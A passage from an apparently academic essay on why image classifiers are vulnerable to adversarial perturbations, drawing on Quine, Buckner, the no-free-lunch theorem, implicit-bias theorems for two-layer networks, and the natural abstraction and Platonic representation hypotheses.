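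The philosopher W. V. Quine tried to explain why some predicates become entrenched. In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) argued that people expect the next emerald to be green because two green emeralds seem more alike to them than two grue emeralds of which only one is green. He thought this sense of similarity was innate, and that it probably fits the world well enough for simple predictions because of natural selection. Creatures whose sense of similarity led them to make badly wrong predictions tended to leave fewer descendants.

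This account of where a human prior could come from still allows experience to shape that prior. Selection tests standards of similarity by their consequences over many generations, which resembles learning from a very long record that no single animal has. The blogger who reprinted a passage of the essay in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) suggests, as a correction, that people inherit dispositions to form measures of similarity and not the measures themselves. If so, part of the difference between human perception and a standard classifier comes from what people see during their lives.

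Quine's view supports trusting our innate standards of similarity as a starting point, but it allows science to drop them when others predict and explain better. As a science matures, it replaces the innate standards with ones drawn from its own theories, under which things count as similar if they play the same part in the workings of nature. Whales look like fish, but biologists group them with other mammals. Buckner concludes that a follower of Quine who cares mainly about successful prediction and control should be willing to start from the features that a neural network detects, even if people find them inscrutable.

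### Alien properties and artefacts

Buckner hesitates to recommend this because a feature can predict well without being a property of the thing under study. Much of the debate had assumed that a network detects either noise, which does not help with new cases, or signal. He adds a third category, artefacts, which are by-products of how data are observed or processed and can still carry useful information.

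- A lens flare in a photograph helps locate the light source and judge its brightness, but its shape and colours owe as much to the lens as to the light.
- Sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest in Germany reliably gave Buckner a visual migraine while he was cycling. For him at that time, the jagged pattern in his visual field was a perfect sign of that forest, though it was no part of the forest.
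- The Gibbs phenomenon appears when someone approximates a signal with a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps from −1 to 1, the sum rises to about 1.18 beside the jump, and adding more waves narrows this overshoot without removing it. The overshoot shows where the jump is, but gives the wrong value for the signal there.

A feature may instead be real but one that people cannot perceive. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, and Buckner notes that plumage that looks dull to a person may show them a strong contrast. Such colours would be "alien" to human perception but would still belong to the plumage. Accuracy on new cases cannot separate the two possibilities, because a model that relied on either the lens flare or the plumage would be accurate.

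He equates "non-robust" with "incomprehensible to humans", although a feature can be non-robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense and still be easy for people to see. His question is really about predictive features that people cannot perceive, whether or not those features are robust.

Buckner proposes three ways to tell artefacts from real features. The first is to sort inscrutable features into types and trace each type to the design choices that produce it. Engineers have already traced the checkerboard patterns in some networks' generated images to the step size of one operation. The second is to look for the same feature with many different methods, as sociologists do when no single survey method is trustworthy. The third is to test whether intervening on the feature changes anything else. Treating the migraine, for example, would have changed nothing about the forest. Buckner concedes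 that this last requirement may be too strict for some sciences.

The non-robust features of CIFAR-10 are a good test of these proposals because so many people have studied them. The features transfer between architectures, so they are unlikely to come from a quirk of one network. But they transferred poorly between learning paradigms in tests by Li and colleagues, and if those tests were fair, this suggests that the features are an artefact of supervised learning. Buckner foresaw the difficulty that researchers do not know which design choices to vary until they know which ones produce a feature. Gorton and Lewis's superposition account is the kind of causal explanation he wanted, though it remains unproven for realistic networks.

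Intervention is harder to apply. Changing the faint pattern in a photograph changes the network's answer without changing the dog, but so does painting over the dog's ears in the photograph. A fair test would have to change the conditions before the picture is taken, for instance by photographing the same animals with different cameras and in different places. If the pattern stayed the same across these photographs, there would be good reason to think it was a property of the animals. A pattern that changed with the camera would resemble the lens flare, and one that changed with the place would reflect where people tend to photograph dogs.

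This exposes a gap in the distinction. A trained network's output depends only on the pixels it receives, so if a feature predicts the label, the pixels must contain information about the label. The network may still present that information in a misleading form, as the sum of waves does near a jump, or the information may have entered through the camera or the choice of pictures. "Artefact" covers all these cases, but they need different remedies. Buckner accepts that what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose. The hundreds of lens flares in J. J. Abrams's *Star Trek* film, for example, were part of the picture the director meant to make.

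### Why learning needs a bias

Computer scientists reached a conclusion much like Goodman's with a counting argument. In his 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Tom Mitchell defined "bias" as any reason, besides fit with the training examples, to prefer one generalisation to another. He argued that a learner without bias can only repeat the labels it has already seen.

For example, suppose each input is a string of three binary digits, and each of the eight possible inputs is labelled 0 or 1. A learner sees that 100, 110 and 101 all have the label 1. There are $2^5 = 32$ ways to label the other five inputs. Each of those inputs is labelled 1 in 16 of them and 0 in the other 16, so the examples favour neither answer. Now suppose the learner considers only rules that copy one digit or reverse it. Of these six rules, only "copy the first digit" fits all three examples,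 so the other five labels are determined. They are determined only because the learner's rules were restricted, and the examples don't justify that restriction.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996 in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, generalises the tie. In its simplest form it concerns a finite set $X$ of inputs with two possible labels and no noise. If $\mathrm{acc}(A,f)$ is the accuracy of a learning algorithm $A$ on inputs outside its training set when the true labelling is $f$, then

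$$\frac{1}{2^{|X|}}\sum_{f} \mathrm{acc}(A,f)=\frac{1}{2}$$

for every algorithm $A$. Any method that beats guessing on some labellings does worse than guessing on others, by the same total amount.

The theorem does not show that each problem needs its own specially designed bias, although people often cite it for this. Its average gives equal weight to every possible labelling, and almost all labellings have no pattern. For example, 1,000 inputs allow $2^{1000}$ labellings. Fewer than $2^{900}$ computer programs are shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one labelling in $2^{100}$ has a description that short. The rest are close to lists of coin tosses, and people could learn nothing from them either. The theorem also gives no special support to human priors, since a learner with exactly human preferences would still average 50%.

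In 2023, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argued in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* that real problems tend to produce data of low Kolmogorov complexity, and that neural networks are biased toward such data. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. They found that networks designed for images could compress the labels of datasets unrelated to images, and that even language models with random, untrained parameters tended to generate simple sequences. If they are right, one broad bias toward simplicity can serve many tasks, without anyone having to design a separate bias for each.

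A preference for simplicity does not fully solve Goodman's problem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic operations, "green" would take a longer program than "grue". Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a large body of data but can change which of two short hypotheses is simpler. Simplicity may also fail to favour robustness. In the earlier example, the two rules that each depend on the sign of one number are equally short and equally accurate, but only one is robust. Something other than simplicity would have to favour that rule, and it might be the way gradient descent, the usual training procedure, searches among the rules that fit.

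## Whether the fault lies in the data or in the learner

Gradient descent might favour robust rules, but it might also be part of the problem. When standard training produces a fragile network, the training examples may have held too little information to pick out a robust rule. Or they may have held enough, and the training procedure failed to use it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, distinguish four explanations, which they regard as mutually exclusive:

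1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but finding a robust classifier takes too much computation.
4. A practical method exists, and nobody has found it yet.

Human vision is evidence that robust classifiers exist, since people classify photographs accurately and small perturbations rarely mislead them. Bubeck and colleagues prove that if every problem in a family has a robust classifier, the number of examples needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. With $2^d$ candidates, where $d$ is the number of values in each input, the number of examples is proportional to $d$. Robustness can still require more data than accuracy does. Bubeck and colleagues discuss a problem by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues in which one example is enough to learn an accurate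 classifier, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{d}$.

The learner in their proof does adversarial training with unlimited computing time. It tries every candidate and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the worst perturbation of each training example. The perturbations to consider must be given in advance, so the proof does not show that labelled examples are enough by themselves.

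Their main result supports the third explanation. It uses the statistical query model, in which a learner never sees single examples and each query returns an average over the data, with a small error. Most common learning methods, including gradient descent, fit this model. Bubeck and colleagues construct a problem that a simple linear rule solves accurately but not robustly. A robust rule also exists, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify it. But any statistical query learner needs exponentially many queries in $d$ to find it, because the robust pattern lies in a few randomly chosen directions where the data closely resemble ordinary noise. Giving the learner the right perturbation set would not help on this problem.

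Photographs may not resemble that construction, since adversarial training already finds partly robust classifiers for them with ordinary amounts of computation. The hardness result shows that computation could be the obstacle, but not how much of the remaining gap it explains.

### The most accurate classifier possible

Comparing a learner with a perfect one helps separate the learner's failures from properties of the data. The Bayes-optimal classifier gives each input its most probable label under the true distribution, and no classifier can be more accurate. If two classes are equally common and have probability densities $p_1$ and $p_2$, it chooses the first class wherever $p_1(x) > p_2(x)$. The rule $x_1 + 20x_2$ in the earlier worked example is Bayes-optimal but fragile in the original units, so even a perfect learner can be fragile.

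Nobody knows these densities for real photographs, so Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, generated images from densities they did know. They took two groups of pictures, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, and fitted a model to each. The model covers a group with many flat patches in the space of pixel values, each with a normal distribution along the patch and slight noise off it. They then drew new training and test images from the models, making 12 sets of faces and 3 of handwritten digits. The images are somewhat blurred but realistic, and the optimal classifier, which they could compute, is close to 100% accurate on every set.

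They prove that the robustness of this classifier depends on how the two classes vary:

- If both classes have the same small noise in every direction and their centres are a distance $D$ apart, then for almost every input no perturbation shorter than $D/2$ changes the answer.
- The same holds for patches, with $D$ as the smallest distance between patches of different classes. This requires that all patches have matching spreads and the same off-patch noise, and that the noise shrinks towards zero. The optimal rule then picks the class with the nearest patch, and a perturbation of length $r$ can change the distance to any patch by at most $r$.
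- If one class has almost no variation in some direction in which the other varies freely, almost every input of the first class is very close to the decision boundary.

The last case can occur even when each input is a single number. Suppose both classes have mean 0, but one has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other of 1. The two densities are equal at about ±0.030, so the optimal classifier assigns anything closer to zero to the narrow class. It is right 98.7% of the time, yet a shift of 0.031 can change its answer for every narrow-class input it classified correctly. None of the three results depends on the number of pixels, which counts against the idea that high dimension alone makes adversarial examples unavoidable.

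Richardson and Weiss made symmetric and asymmetric versions of their image sets. When the task was to tell male from female faces, fooling the optimal classifier took an average $L_2$ change of 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. On these faces, changes below 1.5 are almost impossible to see, and changes of around 3 make a picture look clearly different.

They then trained ordinary learners on the symmetric sets, for which a classifier that is both accurate and robust certainly exists. The table gives the average change needed to fool each classifier on the smiling task.

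| Classifier | Average $L_2$ change needed |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine with a radial kernel | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

A convolutional network, the standard type of image network, applies the same small filters across the whole picture. On all 15 sets, it learned an accurate but vulnerable classifier. Using more filters, more layers, longer training or as many as one million training images did not help. Adversarial training produced a robust network at only one of the settings Richardson and Weiss tried, and that network was much less accurate than the optimal classifier.

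A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. The linear version can only draw a flat boundary, which fits these data badly. With a radial kernel, the machine classifies a new image by a weighted vote of stored training images, with nearby images counting for more. This version learned a robust classifier, while the convolutional network trained on the same images and labels was fragile, so on these sets the fault lies with the network and its training.

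However, the radial kernel measures nearness by straight-line distance, which is also how Richardson and Weiss measured the attacks. Choosing this kernel therefore already gives the learner a preference that suits the perturbation set. The bandwidth, which sets how quickly a stored image's influence fades with distance, also matters. When it is too large, the machine performs much like the fragile linear one.

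### Inputs that the data never contain

If the optimal classifier is sometimes robust, perfect standard training might be all that robustness requires. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, prove that it is, under strong conditions. They begin by changing the definition of an adversarial perturbation, which usually assumes that no allowed change can alter the true label. In their version, a reference classifier $g$, such as human vision, decides whether the label has changed. The adversarial risk of a model $f$ is

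$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\; g(x+\delta)=g(x)} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(x)\big)-\ell\big(f(x),\,g(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. Only changes that leave the reference label alone count, and the model's ordinary mistakes do not count as adversarial ones.

Their theorem assumes that the learner can choose any function and that the reference classifier is Bayes-optimal. Under these assumptions, every classifier that minimises a weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial risk is also Bayes-optimal. If only one classifier is Bayes-optimal, standard training is enough, because the classifier it finds is the reference classifier, so no perturbation can make the two disagree.

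The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the reference classifier is optimal. The worked example has a unique optimal rule, $x_1 + 20x_2$, which is robust relative to itself under the theorem. A person who could perceive only $x_1$ would not be an optimal classifier for that problem, so the theorem would not apply to robustness measured against that person's judgments. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that when the reference classifier is not optimal, reducing ordinary risk can increase adversarial risk, and vice versa. This is the earlier case in which the data work against robustness.

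The requirement of a unique rule fails for a different reason. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. Outside the support of both distributions, $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ are both zero, so comparing them does not determine an answer, and a classifier can give any answer without losing accuracy. If natural images fill only a thin part of the space of pixel values, a small perturbation can move a photograph outside that part, where the optimal answer is undefined. The input (1, −0.1) in the earlier two-number example was outside the support in this way.

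Camera noise gives almost any pattern some probability, so the optimum is in principle defined everywhere, but this helps a learner very little. Suppose the noise in a CIFAR-10 picture is independent for each of the 3,072 values, with a standard deviation of 2/255. An attack that moves every value by 8/255 then lies about 222 standard deviations out along the direction of the attack, and no training set will ever contain a picture like that. The optimal answer there would depend on the extreme tails of the noise, which have little to do with what people see.

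Suggala and colleagues study gradient descent on a problem where only $k$ of the $d$ numbers in each input ever vary and the rest are always zero. The weights on the zeros don't affect the training loss, so gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. If the two classes are far enough apart and the starting weights have a certain size, the resulting linear classifier is as accurate as possible, but an attacker can fool it on at least 95% of inputs. The attacker can make smaller changes when more of the numbers are always zero. With 10,000 such numbers, the starting weights in the theorem have a standard deviation of 0.1, and changing each of those numbers by 0.01 can move the classifier's score by about 8.

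Starting the unused weights at zero or adding a small penalty on large weights would prevent this. Both remedies add a preference about the classifier that does not come from the examples, but neither requires any knowledge of human perception.

Even when the optimum is unique, a learner that only comes close to it can still be vulnerable to small perturbations. In another of their theorems, a linear classifier gives tiny weights to many irrelevant inputs that vary at random. These weights lower accuracy by at most two percentage points, yet small perturbations can fool the classifier on at least 95% of inputs. In this case, more data would provide evidence against those weights, but only very weak evidence.

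### Which solution gradient descent selects

Many settings of a neural network's parameters usually fit the training data, and the tendency of gradient descent to reach some of these rather than others is called its implicit bias. Researchers often credit this bias when large networks work well on new examples. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove that it can also make networks fragile.

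They study networks with two layers, which compute

$$N(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\max\big(0,\; w_j^\top x+b_j\big)$$

Each term is a neuron, which stays silent until its input is large enough to make the expression inside the brackets positive. Earlier work had shown where gradient descent with infinitely small steps ends up if such a network classifies all its training examples correctly and trains with a common type of loss. The parameters, apart from their overall size, approach a solution to the first-order conditions of this problem:

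$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example}$$

Training therefore favours networks that reach a fixed level of confidence with small parameters, although the network it approaches may not have the smallest parameters that could reach that level.

An example from the paper shows why small parameters can be harmful. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples in 10,000 dimensions, each of length 100 and each pointing along a different axis. Half have the label $+1$ and half $-1$. One accurate network gives each example its own neuron and uses a negative $b_j$ to keep that neuron inactive for all the other examples. Changing its answer takes a perturbation of length at least 50. A second network halves the weights $w_j$ and sets every $b_j$ to zero. It gives the same outputs on the training examples with smaller parameters,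 so it scores better on the training criterion. But each neuron is at its activation threshold for every example but its own. A perturbation of length 2.83 can slightly activate all 5,000 neurons of the opposite class, which together reverse the answer.

The general theorem requires training examples of equal length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly perpendicular to one another. The number of examples $m$ can be at most

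$$\frac{d+1}{3\,(p+1)}$$

where $p$ is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different examples. Each class must also make up at least a fixed share of the data. Under these conditions, a single perturbation, added for one class and subtracted for the other, changes the network's answer on every training example. Its length is at most of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, whereas a wide enough network exists that resists perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The result holds for any width and any starting point from which training succeeds.

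The limit on the number of examples is severe, but Vardi and colleagues found the same behaviour beyond it. When they trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random examples, a single small perturbation still reversed the answer on every example at or near the minimum confidence level. These examples made up at least 92% of the training set.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem of Vardi and colleagues from training examples to new ones. The data form $k$ clusters, each with a single label, and the cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular. The training set must contain at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples, but not astronomically many. Two-layer networks that satisfy the same first-order conditions then classify almost all new examples correctly. However, when both labels have a fair share of the clusters, a perturbation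 of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ reverses almost all of those answers, even though a network exists that withstands perturbations of length $\sqrt d/8$.

These assumptions are far from realistic for images of ordinary size. Their condition on the number of clusters is

$$k\Big(\max_{i\ne j}|\langle\mu_i,\mu_j\rangle|+4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1\Big)\le\frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1}{10}$$

where $\mu_i$ are the cluster centres and $\sigma$ is the noise in each coordinate. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, exactly perpendicular centres and noise of only $1/\sqrt d$, it allows at most nine clusters. The theorem does show that fragility can arise without any shortage of information. Frei and colleagues point out that when the noise is this small, a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is both accurate and robust on the same data.

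### Finer labels and a different activation

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, report that in a similar problem, every neuron whose output counts towards the positive class ends up pointing towards the average of all the positive cluster centres, and likewise for the negative class. The network then behaves much like a linear classifier that responds to all $k$ cluster directions at once. An attacker can take a small step against each direction, and the effects add up. A robust network would give each cluster its own neuron, so an attacker would have to overcome one strong feature instead of many weak ones.

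Their proof covers ordinary gradient descent with a finite number of steps, but it assumes more about the set-up. The centres are exactly perpendicular, the second layer is fixed, and the starting weights and step size are very small. The number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$. They describe such choices as convenient for the calculation, and their simulation showed the same averaging with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

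They then changed only the labels, giving each training example the name of its cluster. When the network learns to tell all $k$ clusters apart, the neurons for each cluster align with that cluster's centre. Adding the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative ones gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible order for these data.

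The finer labels do not guarantee robustness on their own. Li, Pan and colleagues also construct a network in which each cluster's neuron points towards its own centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. This network predicts the cluster labels with almost no loss, but perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ can still fool it. Gradient descent avoids this network under the assumptions of their theorem, so the robustness comes from both the labels and the implicit bias of gradient descent.

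In a test on photographs, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one network on the two group labels and another on the original ten, then converted the second network's outputs into a choice between the two groups. The network trained on ten labels was more robust, and a similar comparison on handwritten digits gave the same result. The improvement is relative, however. The standard ResNet-50 of Crawford and colleagues was also trained on all ten labels, and it still lost nearly all its accuracy under attack.

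A change to the network might separate the clusters without any new labels. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, propose a neuron that, for inputs of length 1, multiplies the usual response by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. Setting $p=1$ gives the usual neuron. With $p=3$, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces a quarter of the usual response.

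This heavily penalises averaging. If the positive class has 50 perpendicular clusters, the cosine between any one centre and their average direction is $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14. With $p=3$, a neuron that points along the average therefore responds to a cluster centre with 2% of its usual strength, while a neuron that points straight at the centre keeps its full strength.

Min and Vidal prove results about two classifiers that they write down by hand, for data with $K$ perpendicular cluster centres of length 1 and little noise relative to the number of dimensions. The classifier that averages the clusters fails under perturbations slightly larger than $1/\sqrt K$, which is 0.1 for 100 clusters. The other keeps the clusters separate and, with $p$ of at least 2, withstands almost any perturbation shorter than about 0.71, however many clusters there are.

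Min and Vidal conjecture that, given enough data, a wide network and very small starting weights, gradient descent finds the averaging classifier when $p=1$ and the separate one when $p$ is at least 3 but not too large. Li, Pan and colleagues later proved the $p=1$ case in their own setting. For larger $p$, Min and Vidal offer partial theory and experiments. In some experiments on real datasets, shallow networks with the new neuron were much more robust than ordinary ones.

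### Whether a better learner supplies a prior

The weakest of the three versions of the argument set out earlier holds up well. The clustered problems add cases in which accuracy gives no reason to prefer a robust network to a fragile one. Suggala and colleagues' theorem gives an exception, in which the only optimal rule is the one people use, but the theorem applies to a learner that reaches the optimum exactly.

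Labelled examples of one task can lead to robustness only in a learner whose bias already suits the perturbation set. This qualifies the stronger version, that such examples cannot identify the right invariances. Labels for a single task were enough for the radial kernel and the nearest-neighbour rule to produce robust classifiers, but both methods compare inputs by straight-line distance, and the worked example showed that labels do not determine which distance to use.

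That bias is a prior in the sense used here, though not necessarily a *human* one. Setting $p=3$ gives the network no information about what people can see. It helps because, in these problems, the clusters are far apart under the same distance measure used for the attack.

Finer labels reach the model as training data, so they are not a prior in this sense. People still have to choose the categories, though, and may do so because they think the distinctions matter. The gain in robustness from finer labels counts against the strongest version of the claim, that no data could supply the preference. But the fragile network that Li, Pan and colleagues constructed shows that the learner's bias must also contribute.

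It is less clear how much a general-purpose bias would help on photographs, where straight-line distance is only a rough guide to what people notice. Richardson and Weiss repeated their comparison on real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The machine with the radial kernel again resisted much larger changes than the convolutional network, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was on average 7% lower. It may have missed predictive features that the network used, though Richardson and Weiss searched only briefly for good settings, so some of the gap may be avoidable.

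## Whether more and broader data produce human-like features

Much broader data might single out the features people use, even if photographs sorted into ten classes do not. A model that had to caption pictures, follow objects through video and steer a robot would have less freedom in how it represents the world than one that only sorts CIFAR-10. This is the most serious reply to the claim that robustness has to come from outside the data. One version appeals to the structure of the world, and another to how neural networks change as they grow. A simpler reply, that models just need more data of the same kind, is partly right.

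### More data of the same kind

In the problem by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) mentioned earlier, robustness takes far more examples than accuracy does. A numerical example shows why. Each input has 10,000 values, each with mean 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class, and noise of standard deviation 5. A learner that has seen only one positive example can use that example's values as weights. On a new positive input, the weighted sum averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right. But most of each weight is noise, and an attacker who shifts every value by 0.5 in the direction opposite to its weight's sign can lower the sum by about 20,300, enough to reverse nearly every answer.

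Averaging 100 examples shrinks the noise in each weight from 5 to 0.5. The same attack now lowers the sum by only about 5,000 and changes almost no answers. More data produced robustness here without adversarial training because the most accurate rule, adding up all the values, is robust under the distance used to limit the attacker. In the earlier two-number example, in its original units, more data would only have brought the learner closer to the rule $x_1 + 20x_2$, which is accurate but fragile.

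The extra examples do not need human labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and used it to label 500,000 more pictures. They then trained a robust model on both sets, and its accuracy under attack beat the best earlier results by more than five points. However, they still trained the robust model to be stable under a kind of perturbation they had chosen. The extra pictures made this stability easier to achieve but did not remove the need to train for it.

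### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth uses "abstraction" for a short summary of a system that keeps whatever helps to predict things far away from it. Balls that bounce around in a closed box are an example. Their number, their total energy and the volume of the box stay fixed, while chaotic collisions wipe out all other information about where each ball started. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims:

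- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds the information that is relevant far away.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same summaries.

The hypothesis gives some reason to expect a model trained on broad data to rely more on a dog's ears than on faint pixel patterns. The ears also appear in other photographs of the dog, in videos and in its owner's descriptions. A faint pattern in one photograph may not survive a change of angle or camera, so it should help with fewer predictions.

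Whether more and broader data produce human-like features depends on human-compatibility, for which there is the least evidence. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes an early test on randomly connected networks of variables. The information shared by two distant regions of 110 variables had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. This supports abstractability, at least for this simple kind of system. The test can't measure human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

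Wentworth accepts that a mind's abstractions depend on its needs and surroundings, so islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow. But he claims that the available abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow cannot have concepts that are extremely close but different.

Adversarial examples seem to be evidence against the idea that more and broader data produce human-like features. An ordinary classifier and a person agree about "dog" on almost every photograph, but disagree when some of those photographs are changed very slightly. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues from such cases that different learners do converge on similar concepts, but that this convergence is fragile. It compares learners to sharks and dolphins, which came to look alike because both have to swim fast. Their shared shape also depends on having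 a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look very different. Similarly, networks might acquire human-like concepts only if they share certain constraints with people, such as giving the same answer to a picture at several resolutions.

Wentworth could answer that a classifier trained on narrow data has not learned the natural concept of a dog. If so, the mismatch should fade as the training data becomes broader, which researchers can test.

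Even so, the natural abstractions hypothesis does not imply that models will be robust. A model that learned every concept people have, including that of an ear, could still keep other features, such as the faint pattern, and use them wherever they improved its predictions.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks get larger and more capable, their representations become more alike, even between models of images and models of text. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They argue that these representations are converging on a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things.

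Their main measure asks whether two networks agree on which inputs are similar. For each of $n$ inputs, let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ other inputs that network $A$ places closest to input $i$, and define $N_B(i)$ in the same way for network $B$. The score is the average overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared image models with language models by giving the image models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the matching captions. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with image models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. The score is the average share of ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, so at 0.16 they share fewer than two in ten. Unrelated representations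 would score about 0.01, so 0.16 is still far above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether it is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different models' representations converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to reach the best available solution, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. The first reason comes closest to an argument that broad data could select the features people use, but this depends on the tasks. A model that also had to identify which camera took each picture would benefit from patterns too faint for people to see.

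Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealised world. It consists of discrete events, and each event has exactly one observation in each medium, such as one picture and one sentence. The learner has to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data and a suitable network, the inner product of two representations approaches, up to a constant,

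$$\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}$$

where $P(a\mid b)$ is the probability of observing $a$ near $b$. If $a$ turns up near $b$ four times as often as it does in general, the value is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. These probabilities belong to the events and are the same for pictures and sentences, so both kinds of learner end up with the same similarities.

The one-to-one assumption fails for real observations, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, since a sentence cannot convey everything about a solar eclipse. Adversarial examples also raise the earlier problem of inputs that never occur in the training stream. Two learners could match the formula perfectly and still treat an attacker's altered photograph differently.

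### How much convergence survives calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size can inflate measures of similarity between models' representations. Some measures give even unrelated representations a positive score, and that score rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, which raises the best score even when the representations are unrelated.

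Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and repeat the whole analysis many times, including the choice of the best layers. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, and 1 is the highest possible score, an observed score $T$ becomes

$$\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 would shrink to 0.17.

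Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. For one common measure of overall similarity, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with size. The overlap of nearest neighbours hardly changed, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since shared neighbours are necessary for full convergence but not sufficient. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, raises the possibility that some of the reported alignment reflects spurious correlations instead of a shared reality.

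The remaining agreement is not evidence of robustness, because the neighbours in these tests are different photographs, whereas an adversarial example differs from its original by a few brightness steps per pixel value. Two networks could agree on the neighbours of all 1,024 pictures and still respond in opposite ways to a change that small.

### Agreement with other models and agreement with people

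Networks can also converge on features that people do not use. In the relabelling experiments described earlier, networks of several architectures learned the same non-robust features from the same images. Models may converge because of the data, the architectures that run well on available hardware, or the aims of the people who build them. Huh and colleagues list the last two among the limitations of their argument, and note that researchers often try to imitate human performance.

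Agreement with people therefore needs its own tests, and some results are favourable. Huh and colleagues built one map of colours from how often they occur together in images and another from language models trained only on text. Both roughly matched the layout of colours in human perception. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) spells out that if models and brains both approach a common representation of reality, then larger models, models trained on more tasks and models that combine several media should all match brain activity better. Shen, Zhao and colleagues, in *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, compared 630 image and language models with brain scans of four people looking at natural images, and report large-scale evidence of such convergence. But models and people already agree about most labels for ordinary pictures, so these pictures are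 a weak test of whether the two use the same features.

Distorted pictures are a harder test. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected 85,120 responses from 90 people to pictures with altered contrast, added noise and other changes, and compared them with the responses of models trained on between about a million and a billion images. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the distorted sets, but failed on different pictures than people did. Most models made similar errors to one another, even when they were trained with quite different objectives. In many cases, a training set ten to a thousand times larger brought a model's errors closer to those of people, though a substantial gap remained.

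Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) found instead that networks' agreement with human strategies for recognising objects fell as the networks became more accurate on ImageNet. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* compared 84 networks with three sets of data on how people recognise objects, including records of which parts of a picture people consider important.

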